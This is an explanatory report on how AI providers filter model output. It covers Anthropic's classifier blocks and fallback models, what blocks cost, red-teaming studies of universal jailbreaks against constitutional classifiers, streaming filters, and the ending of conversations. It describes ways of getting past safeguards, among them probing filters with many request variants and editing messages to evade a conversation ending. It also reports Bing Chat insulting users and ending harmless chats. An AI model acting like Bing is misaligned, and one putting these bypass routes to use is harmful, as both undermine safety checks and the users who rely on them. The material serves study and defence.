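Opus receives only Fable's visible text. Claude models can reason privately before and during an answer, and Anthropic says the API does not pass this reasoning to the second model. Opus therefore has to continue the explanation without Fable's plan for it. It might take the explanation in a different direction, or decline to continue because the rest of the answer would be the dangerous part.

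If the application doesn't stream, the API drops Fable's 150 tokens and Opus starts from the original request without seeing them. The user sees one complete answer by one model. This is safer than streaming because none of Fable's text reaches the user, but the wait is longer.

Anthropic advises developers without fallback to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it, but with fallback and streaming, the API keeps the same text and continues from it. Both approaches make sense if the concern is mainly where the answer was heading, since a harmless opening can lead to a harmful second half. But if the classifier reacted late and the 150 tokens already include the harmful part, switching to Opus does not remove it.

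### What a blocked request costs

Anthropic charges API customers by the token, with separate prices for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). *Claude Fable 5* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

In a sample response in Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5 blocks a request as a cybersecurity risk and Opus 4.8 answers it. The request is 535 input tokens for Fable and 412 for Opus, presumably because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Opus's answer is 264 tokens. The table below uses these counts and adds a case in which the block comes after 150 tokens.

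| What happens | Charge for Fable 5 | Charge for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber block before any output, no fallback | Nothing | None |
| Bio block before any output, no fallback | 535 input tokens, about 0.5 cents | None |
| Block after 150 tokens, no fallback | 535 input and 150 output tokens, about 1.3 cents | None |
| Cyber block before any output, then Opus 4.8 answers | Nothing | 412 input and 264 output tokens at Opus 4.8's prices |
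| Cyber block after 150 tokens, then Opus 4.8 answers, no streaming | 535 input and 150 output tokens, about 1.3 cents | 412 input and 264 output tokens at Opus 4.8's prices |

In the last case, the developer pays for 150 tokens that nobody sees. If the response were streamed, the user would see those tokens, and Opus would also have to process them before continuing, which should add to its input.

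The difference between the first two rows is recent. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks when they involved biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

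Someone can look for a gap in a filter by sending many versions of the same request and seeing which ones get through. The failed attempts cost nothing if blocked requests are free, but at Fable 5's prices, a million blocked biology requests of 535 tokens each would cost $5,350. That wouldn't stop a well-funded company or government, but it would discourage some people, and it would require a means of payment that somebody might trace. Blocked requests also count against an account's rate limits, which slows the attempt down.

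Charging for a block is harder to defend if the request was legitimate. Anthropic says it chose the three categories because its false positive rates are lowest there. Yet the same help page says that the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 catch "a large fraction" of biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, and advises against using those models for professional biology research. Anthropic may not count such blocks as mistakes, which would reconcile the two statements. If its policy is to keep Fable from answering most virology questions, the classifier is meant to block honest virologists too. Those virologists may still consider the block a mistake, and they pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

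Switching models during a long conversation adds a second cost. Anthropic lets developers cache the earlier part of a conversation so that the model can reread it at a lower price. Each model has its own cache, so a switch means writing the whole conversation to a new one. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading from it costs a tenth of the normal price. Switching models in a 100,000-token conversation would therefore cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 if the second model had been used from the start.

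Anthropic refunds this difference through a fallback credit. It applies the credit automatically when its own servers handle the switch. Developers who write their own retry have to claim it within five minutes and send the same conversation unchanged. Haiku 5.5 comes with no credit.

### Access for people with legitimate reasons

A security tester whose job is to break into systems will trigger these classifiers regularly, however well they work. Anthropic therefore checks who the tester is and then loosens the safeguards.

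Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open only to customers on paid plans. Until 6 October 2026, it offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then replaced this with three tiers, which cover Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models in those families. Applicants provide details for verification, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but Anthropic gives them only the Defense access tier.

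Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier version of the programme's help page, separated high-risk work from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a mass scale. Anthropic regarded the prohibited uses as almost always malicious, and applicants could not use the ordinary application form to get those blocks lifted.

A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research. Unlike the cybersecurity programme, it has no tier for individuals, so a student or amateur biologist with a legitimate question will usually get the fallback model. Customers on the Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 for security work without joining the cybersecurity programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

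Verification bases the decision to allow a request on who sent it rather than on its text. This helps with dual-use questions, which can't be judged by their text alone. It also gives attackers a reason to steal or buy a verified account, which may be why Anthropic asks applicants about their own security.

### How fast the rules change

At first, Anthropic left developers to switch models when a request was blocked. When it released Sonnet 4.5 with filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it advised them to detect blocks and retry on the older Sonnet 4. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with three block categories and Opus 4.8 as the only automatic fallback. In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier to reduce false positives. By the autumn there were five categories, and blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5.

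In the latest change, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products, Help Net Security reports. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false positives or borderline cases. But the figure compares two totals and does not give an error rate. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 requests in some period and Fable 5.2 would have blocked 45. Those 45 could all be attacks, or most of them could come from students. The comparison also does not give the number of harmful requests that got through, which is needed to check the claim about robustness.

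The rest of the documentation has the same limit. It sets out what should happen once a classifier flags a request, down to the individual token, but not how often classifiers flag requests they shouldn't or miss ones they should. Anthropic writes that users of Fable 5 should expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, but gives no number. Independent tests and users' complaints about wrong blocks are two sources of evidence on these errors.

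### How other companies' filters compare

OpenAI's API also has a field called "refusal", but as of 2025 it held the text of a refusal written by the model itself. When a content filter removed part of an answer, the API returned a separate finish reason, "content_filter". Anthropic's "refusal" code is mainly for classifier blocks, so a researcher who used that label to count refusals from both companies would be comparing different things.

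OpenAI has used model switching for another purpose. In September 2025 it said that ChatGPT would begin to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models like GPT-5 Thinking, which it expects to handle them better. Anthropic's fallback instead switches to a less capable model to keep certain abilities out of users' reach.

Google gives developers more control over the filter. According to its 2025 Gemini API documentation, developers could adjust the blocking threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, but could not turn off the protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children. If a prompt was blocked, the API returned a block reason and no answer. For a blocked answer, it returned a finish reason, with separate codes for safety, prohibited content, forbidden terms,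 sensitive personal information and text that repeated a source too closely.

Google's adjustable filters were based on the probability that content was unsafe, whereas Microsoft's filters on Azure graded its severity. A fistfight in a novel, for example, is almost certainly violent but not very severe, so a filter based on probability could block it while one based on severity let it through. Both kinds of filter have difficulty with a vague question that has a small chance of leading to something terrible. Developers who move an application from one service to the other can't simply copy the threshold, even though both companies used the words low, medium and high.

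Microsoft also treated a blocked prompt as an error, whereas Anthropic reports a success. When the filter stopped an answer, Azure returned a normal response with the finish reason "content_filter". Like Amazon's service, Azure by default checked streamed text before releasing it, and developers could choose an asynchronous mode that showed the text before checking it.

Microsoft said that in the asynchronous mode, its warning would arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 English words. The delay hardly matters for an insult, since the damage is done in the first sentence, but 170 words of dangerous instructions could include a complete step. Microsoft recommended that developers who chose this mode add their own measures, such as redacting the text once the warning arrived.

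## Tests of filters that read an answer as it is written

Microsoft promises a warning within 1,000 characters, but how much harmful text gets through depends on how soon the classifier recognises it. Anthropic has published two papers on classifiers that check answers during streaming, and other developers have released streaming filters that anyone can download and run.

### Predicting the rest of an answer

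Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier to read prompts before they reached the model and another to read the model's answers. Each classifier is a language model with extra training for this task. The name comes from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of rules in plain English that divides topics into permitted and restricted. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of school chemistry and restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals. The researchers had a language model write prompts and answers to fit the rules, then trained the classifiers on them.

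The classifier that reads answers computes a raw score, *z*, after every token. A standard formula converts the score into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that the whole answer, including the part the model has not written yet, will be harmful. A raw score of 3 gives a probability of about 0.95. If the probability rises above a fixed threshold, the service stops the stream.

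The table gives example scores for two invented answers. Answer A gives dangerous instructions from token 61 onwards. Answer B is a harmless chemistry lesson that briefly touches on a worrying topic. The real classifier produces a score after every token, but the table shows one every 20 tokens to keep it short.

| Tokens written | Score for A (harmful) | Score for B (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
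| 40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the service stops both answers after 80 tokens. By then the user has seen 20 tokens of A's instructions, and a student reading B misses the rest of a legitimate lesson. At a threshold of 0.9, the service lets B finish but doesn't stop A until token 120, after the user has seen 60 tokens of instructions.

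A threshold of 0.7 would stop A at token 100 and let B, the lesson, finish. No threshold can stop A sooner without also blocking B, because B scores at least as high as A for the first 80 tokens. To show users less of A, the developer needs a better classifier or has to hold text back before showing it.

### How the classifier learns

The training examples are finished answers with a label, *y*, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Training adjusts the classifier to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For an answer of *T* tokens, the loss is:

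Loss = λ × *L*(next token) + the sum, for *k* = 1 to *T*, of *L*(*y*, *pₖ*)

The first part of the loss measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, as an ordinary language model does. It keeps the classifier from losing too much of what it had already learned, and λ sets the weight of this part. The second part compares the label with the prediction after each token, *pₖ*. If the answer is harmful, the penalty at that token is −log *pₖ*, which is large when *pₖ* is low. If the answer is harmless, the penalty is −log(1 − *pₖ*). In the example, B is harmless, so its score of 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.92 and its score of 0.10 gives a penalty of 0.11.

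This loss treats each position separately, but in use a single high score ends the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also trained on the cumulative maximum, which is the highest probability so far:

*mₖ* = the largest of *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₖ*

For answer B, the cumulative maximum reaches 0.60 at token 80 and stays there, even though the ordinary score falls to 0.10. This reflects what the student would see, because a service with a threshold of 0.5 would have cut off the lesson by token 80 and couldn't restore it at token 120. In training, B's peak now counts as a mistake at every later token, so the classifier learns to give a high score only when it is confident about the whole answer.

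The drawback is that each adjustment then depends on the highest-scoring token alone, which can make training unstable. The researchers started with the individual probabilities and moved gradually to the maximum:

Prediction = (1 − ω) × *pₖ* + ω × *mₖ*

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Streaming also made the filters somewhat less accurate. In a comparison of two designs, classifiers that output a verdict in words did better than classifiers that output a number. The researchers used words for the prompt classifier but a number for the answer classifier, because a number made token-by-token checks simpler to build.

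### Paying people to attack it

Anthropic tested the first version by red teaming, or having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It recruited the attackers through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and roughly 183 actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions Claude answered.

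The red teamers were trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues worry more about these than about single leaks because someone without training would need help with many steps in a row. They give the example of an invented process with 50 steps. With an unrestricted model's help, the person has a 95% chance of completing each step. With only the information the best red teamer extracted, the average chance falls to 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8% in the first case and about two in a million in the second. The calculation assumes that every step is independent and that a person who fails can't ask again, so the real gap is probably smaller.

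The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, based on usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is a cautious estimate from the low end of that range. The participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. No report answered more than five in the full detail of an unrestricted model, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

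One report did seem to succeed on all ten. Anthropic investigated and found that a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer. That is perhaps 85 words, half as many as Microsoft's asynchronous mode may let through by design. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different parts of the defence switched on:

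| Defence | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Model's own training to refuse | About 14% |
| With the prompt classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier that reads prompts. The streaming classifier then stopped about three-quarters of the small share of jailbreak attempts that remained.

The bigger problem is that this version blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. The red-teaming result is good evidence that a pair of classifiers can withstand many determined attackers, but only when the developer accepts a very high rate of false positives.

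### A version that lets people work

Sharma and colleagues then built a second system that covered only chemical weapons. They used a smaller model for the classifiers, wrote a much longer list of permitted topics and set the thresholds again. This time they tested the system automatically, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data. It stopped over 95% of them. Without the classifiers, the chatbot refused 14%.

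The researchers had discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, so the test consisted of attempts with some prospect of success rather than typical ones. This filter had an acceptable rate of false positives, but only software had attacked it. The 405 invited attackers had tested a different filter, and its impressive results against them came with the blocking of almost half of all traffic.

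A test on complete answers can also miss late stops, because a filter that reacts only at the last line still counts as having caught the answer. The researchers looked for late stops in 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the streaming classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token that crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, so the system stopped 1.17% of all attempts too late.

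About 330 of the 10,000 got through completely. Counting late stops as failures too raises the total by about a third. The language model judged each fragment by comparing it with an unrestricted model's complete answer, so it may have passed a short fragment that contained the one detail a knowledgeable attacker needed.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's prices and assumed, for simplicity, that the classifier reads each finished answer once. In their sample of real traffic, the average request had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the extra computation is spent reading prompts and attached files.

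### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The second system raised the share of Claude.ai conversations that ended in a refusal or a block by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million. The estimate comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38% is 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be 2,000 or 5,000 per million.

Suppose that 100 of the million requests are real attempts to get help with a chemical weapon, and that the filter catches 95 of them. The other 3,705 of the 3,800 blocks are then false positives, which is 97.5% of the total. This filter is very accurate by most standards, since it stops 95% of the attempts and lets through more than 99.6% of everything else. Most of its blocks are still mistakes because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Even if misuse were ten times as common, three-quarters of the blocks would be mistakes.

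A single block is therefore weak evidence that the user meant harm. A company that suspended accounts after one block would mostly suspend people who meant no harm.

False positives are also more common for some subjects and levels of difficulty than others. In 1,000 chemistry conversations that the researchers selected from a public collection, Claude refused 3.6% of requests by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase across all traffic. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 1.5% for one general exam and 26% for a graduate-level one. People who know the most chemistry are therefore the most likely to be blocked by mistake. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, so part of the problem seems to be that the filter isn't good enough at chemistry.

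### Reading the question with the answer

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that participants in further red teaming, with 695,000 queries, had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the earlier design. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find.

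One weakness of the streaming classifier was that it checked the answer without the question. A sentence such as "yes, 40 minutes at that temperature is enough" could be about roasting a chicken or making a weapon. Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as it is written, together with the prompt. In 226,000 test queries, participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to discover. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier design, because a larger model had to process every answer.

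To reduce compute, the researchers put a lighter first stage in front of it. This stage checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the second. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to another check rather than a block.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and the probe multiplies those numbers by a set of weights and adds them up. The probe doesn't need a second model to read the text, which greatly reduces the computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Google's Gemma models, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the second-stage classifier, so for suspicious exchanges the system combines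 their raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

The researchers trained the probe with a new loss to fix a flaw in the older one. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one then turns into instructions for a weapon. The older loss compares the prediction at every token with the label of the whole answer, so the same opening is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The classifier's best prediction for that opening is therefore 0.5, even though it is harmless. The new loss gives each token a weight that grows exponentially with its raw score. With the researchers' settings, a token with a raw score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

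The researchers also average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't cause the filter to flag an entire answer. This should reduce false positives, but it probably makes the filter slightly slower to react when an answer suddenly becomes harmful.

| System | Cost of filtering, compared with last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic blocked |
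|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final version's filtering uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's. This is mostly because the stage that needs the most computation is now used so little.

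The researchers ran the final version on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real requests without acting on them. Out of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system would have blocked 500 (0.05%). Under the same invented assumption that 95 blocks were correct, the other 405 would still be mistakes.

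When Cunningham and colleagues measured their new system alongside the last generation, the new system blocked 0.05% and the older one 0.073%, an improvement of about a third. Both intermediate designs blocked less than the final one. The researchers also compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which would suggest that false positives fell by almost 90%, but those figures come from different filters with different rules, measured on different traffic.

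The security gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none by luck is about one in nine. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version and found no universal jailbreak. But the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

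### Filters that anyone can download

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a filter that outsiders can run on their own computers, unlike Anthropic's classifiers. After each token, it labels the text safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label is for material that some services would allow and others wouldn't. The filter flags an answer only when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, which prevents a flag based on one isolated label.

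Qwen3Guard-Stream was trained to detect where the harm in an answer begins, whereas Anthropic's first classifier was trained to predict how the whole answer would turn out. To find that starting point in a training example, the Qwen Team cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model assessed only the text up to that token. The team marked the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harm.

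Such filters are usually scored by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe answers that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 100. On seven sets of English answers, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1, from smallest to largest. Versions that waited for the complete answer averaged 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9, so the filters that judged answers as they were written scored two or three points lower. These averages are a little generous. For each test set, the Qwen Team used the better of two scores, one counting controversial answers as safe and the other counting them as unsafe, whereas a real service would have to pick one setting.

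*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) presents a smaller open filter from the company Astroware AI. The filter stops an answer after one token with a probability of at least 0.975, or after two in a row of at least 0.70. The first rule catches short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that drift steadily towards harm. With the invented scores above, these rules would stop answer A at token 120 and let the chemistry lesson finish.

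On six English test sets, HaloGuard 2.0 averaged an F1 of 83.6 and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model averaged 81.0. HaloGuard flagged 14.3% of the safe answers and missed 19.5% of the unsafe ones. Its results varied widely between test sets, and on one it missed 30% of unsafe answers. A separate version for 17 languages missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

A false positive rate of 14.3% would be far too high in a chatbot, where it would interrupt about one in seven harmless answers. But test sets are much harder than ordinary traffic because they deliberately include safe answers about dangerous subjects. Close to half of the answers in these six sets are unsafe, a far larger share than in a real service. F1 is useful for ranking filters, but it can't predict how often one would interrupt a normal user.

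A filter that sees the prompt may judge the prompt instead of the answer. To test for this, Lenin and colleagues wrote 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but only one turns harmful partway through. An early version of the filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the harmless answer alone. The filter was judging the prompt and largely ignoring the answer. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began, which could be mistaken for predicting the harm if the harmless answers weren't also tested.

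This is because only 2.2% of the harmful answers in the training data had any safe text before the harm, so the prompt alone was nearly always enough to guess the label. The researchers wrote 106,043 new examples in matched pairs, trained a second version on them and released an average of the two versions. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

But averaging undid some of the gains from training on the new examples. In an earlier round, the version with only the corrective training detected 72.6% of harm that began mid-answer, while the averaged version detected 47.6%. Detecting such harm is the main reason to read an answer while the model is writing it. The averaged version still had the higher F1 on the test sets, 81.0 against 76.3.

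The usual way of scoring allows this. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with two other streaming filters, SCM and Kelp, counts an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point, so a filter that reacts before the harm gets the same score as one that reacts on the last word. Lenin and colleagues warn that the user has already received any text written between the start of the harm and when the filter stops the answer. They suggest that services hold back a short buffer of text for the most serious subjects, much as Amazon's service does by default.

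They report that the filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, but that is an average over 64 answers that one processor checks at the same time. Checking one token from each answer takes about 24 milliseconds, so the filter can check only about 42 tokens per second in any single answer. A chatbot that writes faster than that would have to wait for the filter or let unchecked text through.

### What the developers' own tests leave open

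In every case above, the people who built the filter also chose the test. HaloGuard 2.0's developers picked its two thresholds on the same six test sets that they report. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and scored the other half, the average F1 was still 83.3, so that choice had little effect on the score. But they had also collected the filter's errors on those sets and used them as models for new training examples. Although they kept copies of the test answers out of the training data, which prevents memorisation, the filter had still practised the kinds of question it had done badly on. It might therefore score lower on another company's test set.

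The labels in these tests are also unreliable. The researchers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and concluded that about a fifth involved a wrong label in the test set and nearly as many involved a disagreement about policy. Some of the counted missed harms and false positives therefore reflect disagreement about where to draw the line.

The main doubt about the tests of Anthropic's classifiers is who carries out the attacks. No participant in the paid programme got the two-stage version to answer every target question in full detail. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. British and American government safety bodies have also attacked versions of the system, but the vulnerability counts come from Anthropic's own programme. An attacker with a government's resources, or one who would earn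 more from a working jailbreak than from reporting it, has little reason to join that programme.

Both papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers on Anthropic's current models also block requests about cybersecurity and rival AI models. A filter that recognises requests about nerve agents may be poor at distinguishing a penetration tester's request from a malicious hacker's.

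The 0.05% figure includes all blocks, whether correct or mistaken, as do Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.2. To work out the error rate, human reviewers would need to check a random sample of the flagged conversations, which outside researchers don't have.

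## Statements and simulations on ending conversations and suspending accounts

When a filter blocks a message, the user can usually send another one immediately. Ending the conversation or suspending the account prevents this. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from company announcements, press reports and one large set of simulations.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine that used OpenAI's technology. According to The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), a report by Bloomberg, the chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told a New York Times columnist that he was not happily married.

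Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also copied the user's tone at times, so a hostile user could get a hostile reply. Microsoft added that such replies took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see them.

On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation from the model's context. Microsoft justified the limit in another *The new Bing & Edge* post by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a five-turn session has ten messages, so the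 limit also stopped conversations far shorter than those.

Testers asked for longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 a day. It also put a turn counter under each reply so that users could see how close they were to the limit. By the end of March the limits had reached 20 turns per session and 200 a day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

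Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), a document on the product's safeguards, presents the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", the tendency of long chats to become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. Microsoft did not present it as a defence against jailbreaks, though it would obstruct any attempt that needs a long build-up. The limit requires no judgement about what the user wants, so it stops harmless and harmful conversations at the same point.

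Bing also ended chats because of their subject, often with poor judgement. The Bloomberg reporter clicked on Bing's suggested follow-up question about how it felt to be a search engine. Bing replied that it would "prefer not to continue this conversation", then gave several blank responses to her next message. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot, it ended the chat with "This conversation is over. Goodbye."

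gHacks' *Microsoft trying to make Bing Chat AI emotionless* describes the same silence after a closing message, which lasted until the user pressed the button for a new topic. When asked about its favourite film, however, Bing declined to answer but left the conversation open. A user could hardly have predicted which question would get a refusal and which would end the chat.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) suggests that an automated classifier could trigger these endings, or that the model could be following its hidden instructions. Users published what they believed to be copies of those instructions, including an order to end the conversation in case of confrontation or stress. The copies may not be accurate, but they would fit the report in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* that Bing angrily ended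 chats after users questioned its answers.

Microsoft's April document says that when a classifier flags something, Bing may withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. Ending the chat isn't among these examples. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often, and Ensign and colleagues suggest that Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. If so, ending a harmless chat did the company less harm than another embarrassing headline would have.

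### How Claude ends a conversation

Anthropic's August 2025 feature gives Claude a tool, a command it can write instead of an ordinary reply to make the app close the conversation. Ensign and colleagues describe the instructions that came with the tool in July 2025, a month before the announcement. These instructions limited the tool to a last resort and required Claude to give an explicit warning first. If the user asked to end the chat, Claude also had to make sure the user understood that the ending was permanent.

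Anthropic makes an exception for users who may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, whose conversations Claude is not supposed to end. The July instructions were broader and ruled out the tool in any case of potential suicide, self-harm, mental health crisis or violent harm. The exception keeps a conversation open when the user may need help most, but it also covers some of the most alarming users.

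Ensign and colleagues wrote prompts in which someone was in immediate danger. In one, a user claimed to have planted a bomb in a crowded building and wanted help hiding the evidence. The model refused such requests but did not end the chat. The researchers explain that by continuing the conversation, it might still talk the user out of the attack.

When Claude ends a conversation, the user's other conversations are not affected. The user can open a new chat or edit an earlier message in the closed one, which creates a new branch from that point. For example, if a novelist has exchanged 200 messages with Claude about a book and the last few turned abusive, the novelist can reword message 190 and continue with everything before it intact.

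A person trying to get banned instructions can use the same option to keep all the earlier context and remove the messages that led to the conversation ending, so the feature is by design a weak barrier to jailbreak attempts.

Claude's ability to end conversations can also be hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude "just kept chatting" when the writer tried to make it end one. The article doesn't describe what the writer typed or for how long, so this one attempt can't establish whether the feature was faulty. A model that ends conversations only as a last resort should keep talking through most such attempts.

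Anthropic's announcement names only Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the company has since released several newer Opus models. The announcement gives no rate of use, only an assurance that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. *Conversation management*, a section of Anthropic's help centre, lists 11 articles and is recent enough to mention Sonnet 5.5. Three of the articles explain why Claude switched models, and none covers ended conversations. A missing help page is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the feature, especially if few people encounter it.

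At least one other product has given a model more power over its users. Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets the model block a user from all conversations for as long as it chooses. The block can be permanent, though Ensign and colleagues write that this tends to happen only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service.

### Whether a model needs a way out

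Anthropic developed the feature mainly for the possible welfare of the model, and mentions safeguards only as a further benefit. It does not claim that Claude has feelings. It argues that nobody knows whether a model's interests matter morally, and that an easy precaution makes sense if they might.

Anthropic makes this argument at greater length in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have. (The list of rules behind its safety classifiers, also called a constitution, is separate.) The company calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" in this document but considers the question serious enough to warrant caution. Fortune (2026) described this as an unusual public stance for a technology company and reported that Anthropic, unlike other laboratories, had an internal team working on model welfare.

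Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested how it responded to harmful requests. The model showed a strong preference against taking part and a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to end the conversation when it could. These reactions appeared mainly when a user persisted after repeated refusals, which is why the conversation-ending feature applies only to persistent abuse.

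Ensign and colleagues also raise the issue of consent, since a model has to answer the next message even after a user has abused it at length and it has written that it wants to stop. They speculate that letting a model end conversations could also improve safety, because a system placed in situations at odds with its preferences might behave worse, as people sometimes do.

The main objection to Anthropic's tests is that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably also produce text expressing aversion to them, whether or not it felt anything. The tests are therefore better evidence of how Claude behaves than of whether that behaviour matters to Claude. AI researchers similarly stressed in 2023 that Bing's replies only gave the appearance of feelings. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude may have little ability to observe its own states, and that Claude's training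 makes the likelihood of sentience hard to judge.

If models have no welfare, the feature wastes engineering effort and interrupts some conversations for no benefit. Anthropic can reply that the loss is small because endings are rare and users can go back and edit their messages. That defence is reasonable, but no rate has been published, so outsiders can't check that endings are rare.

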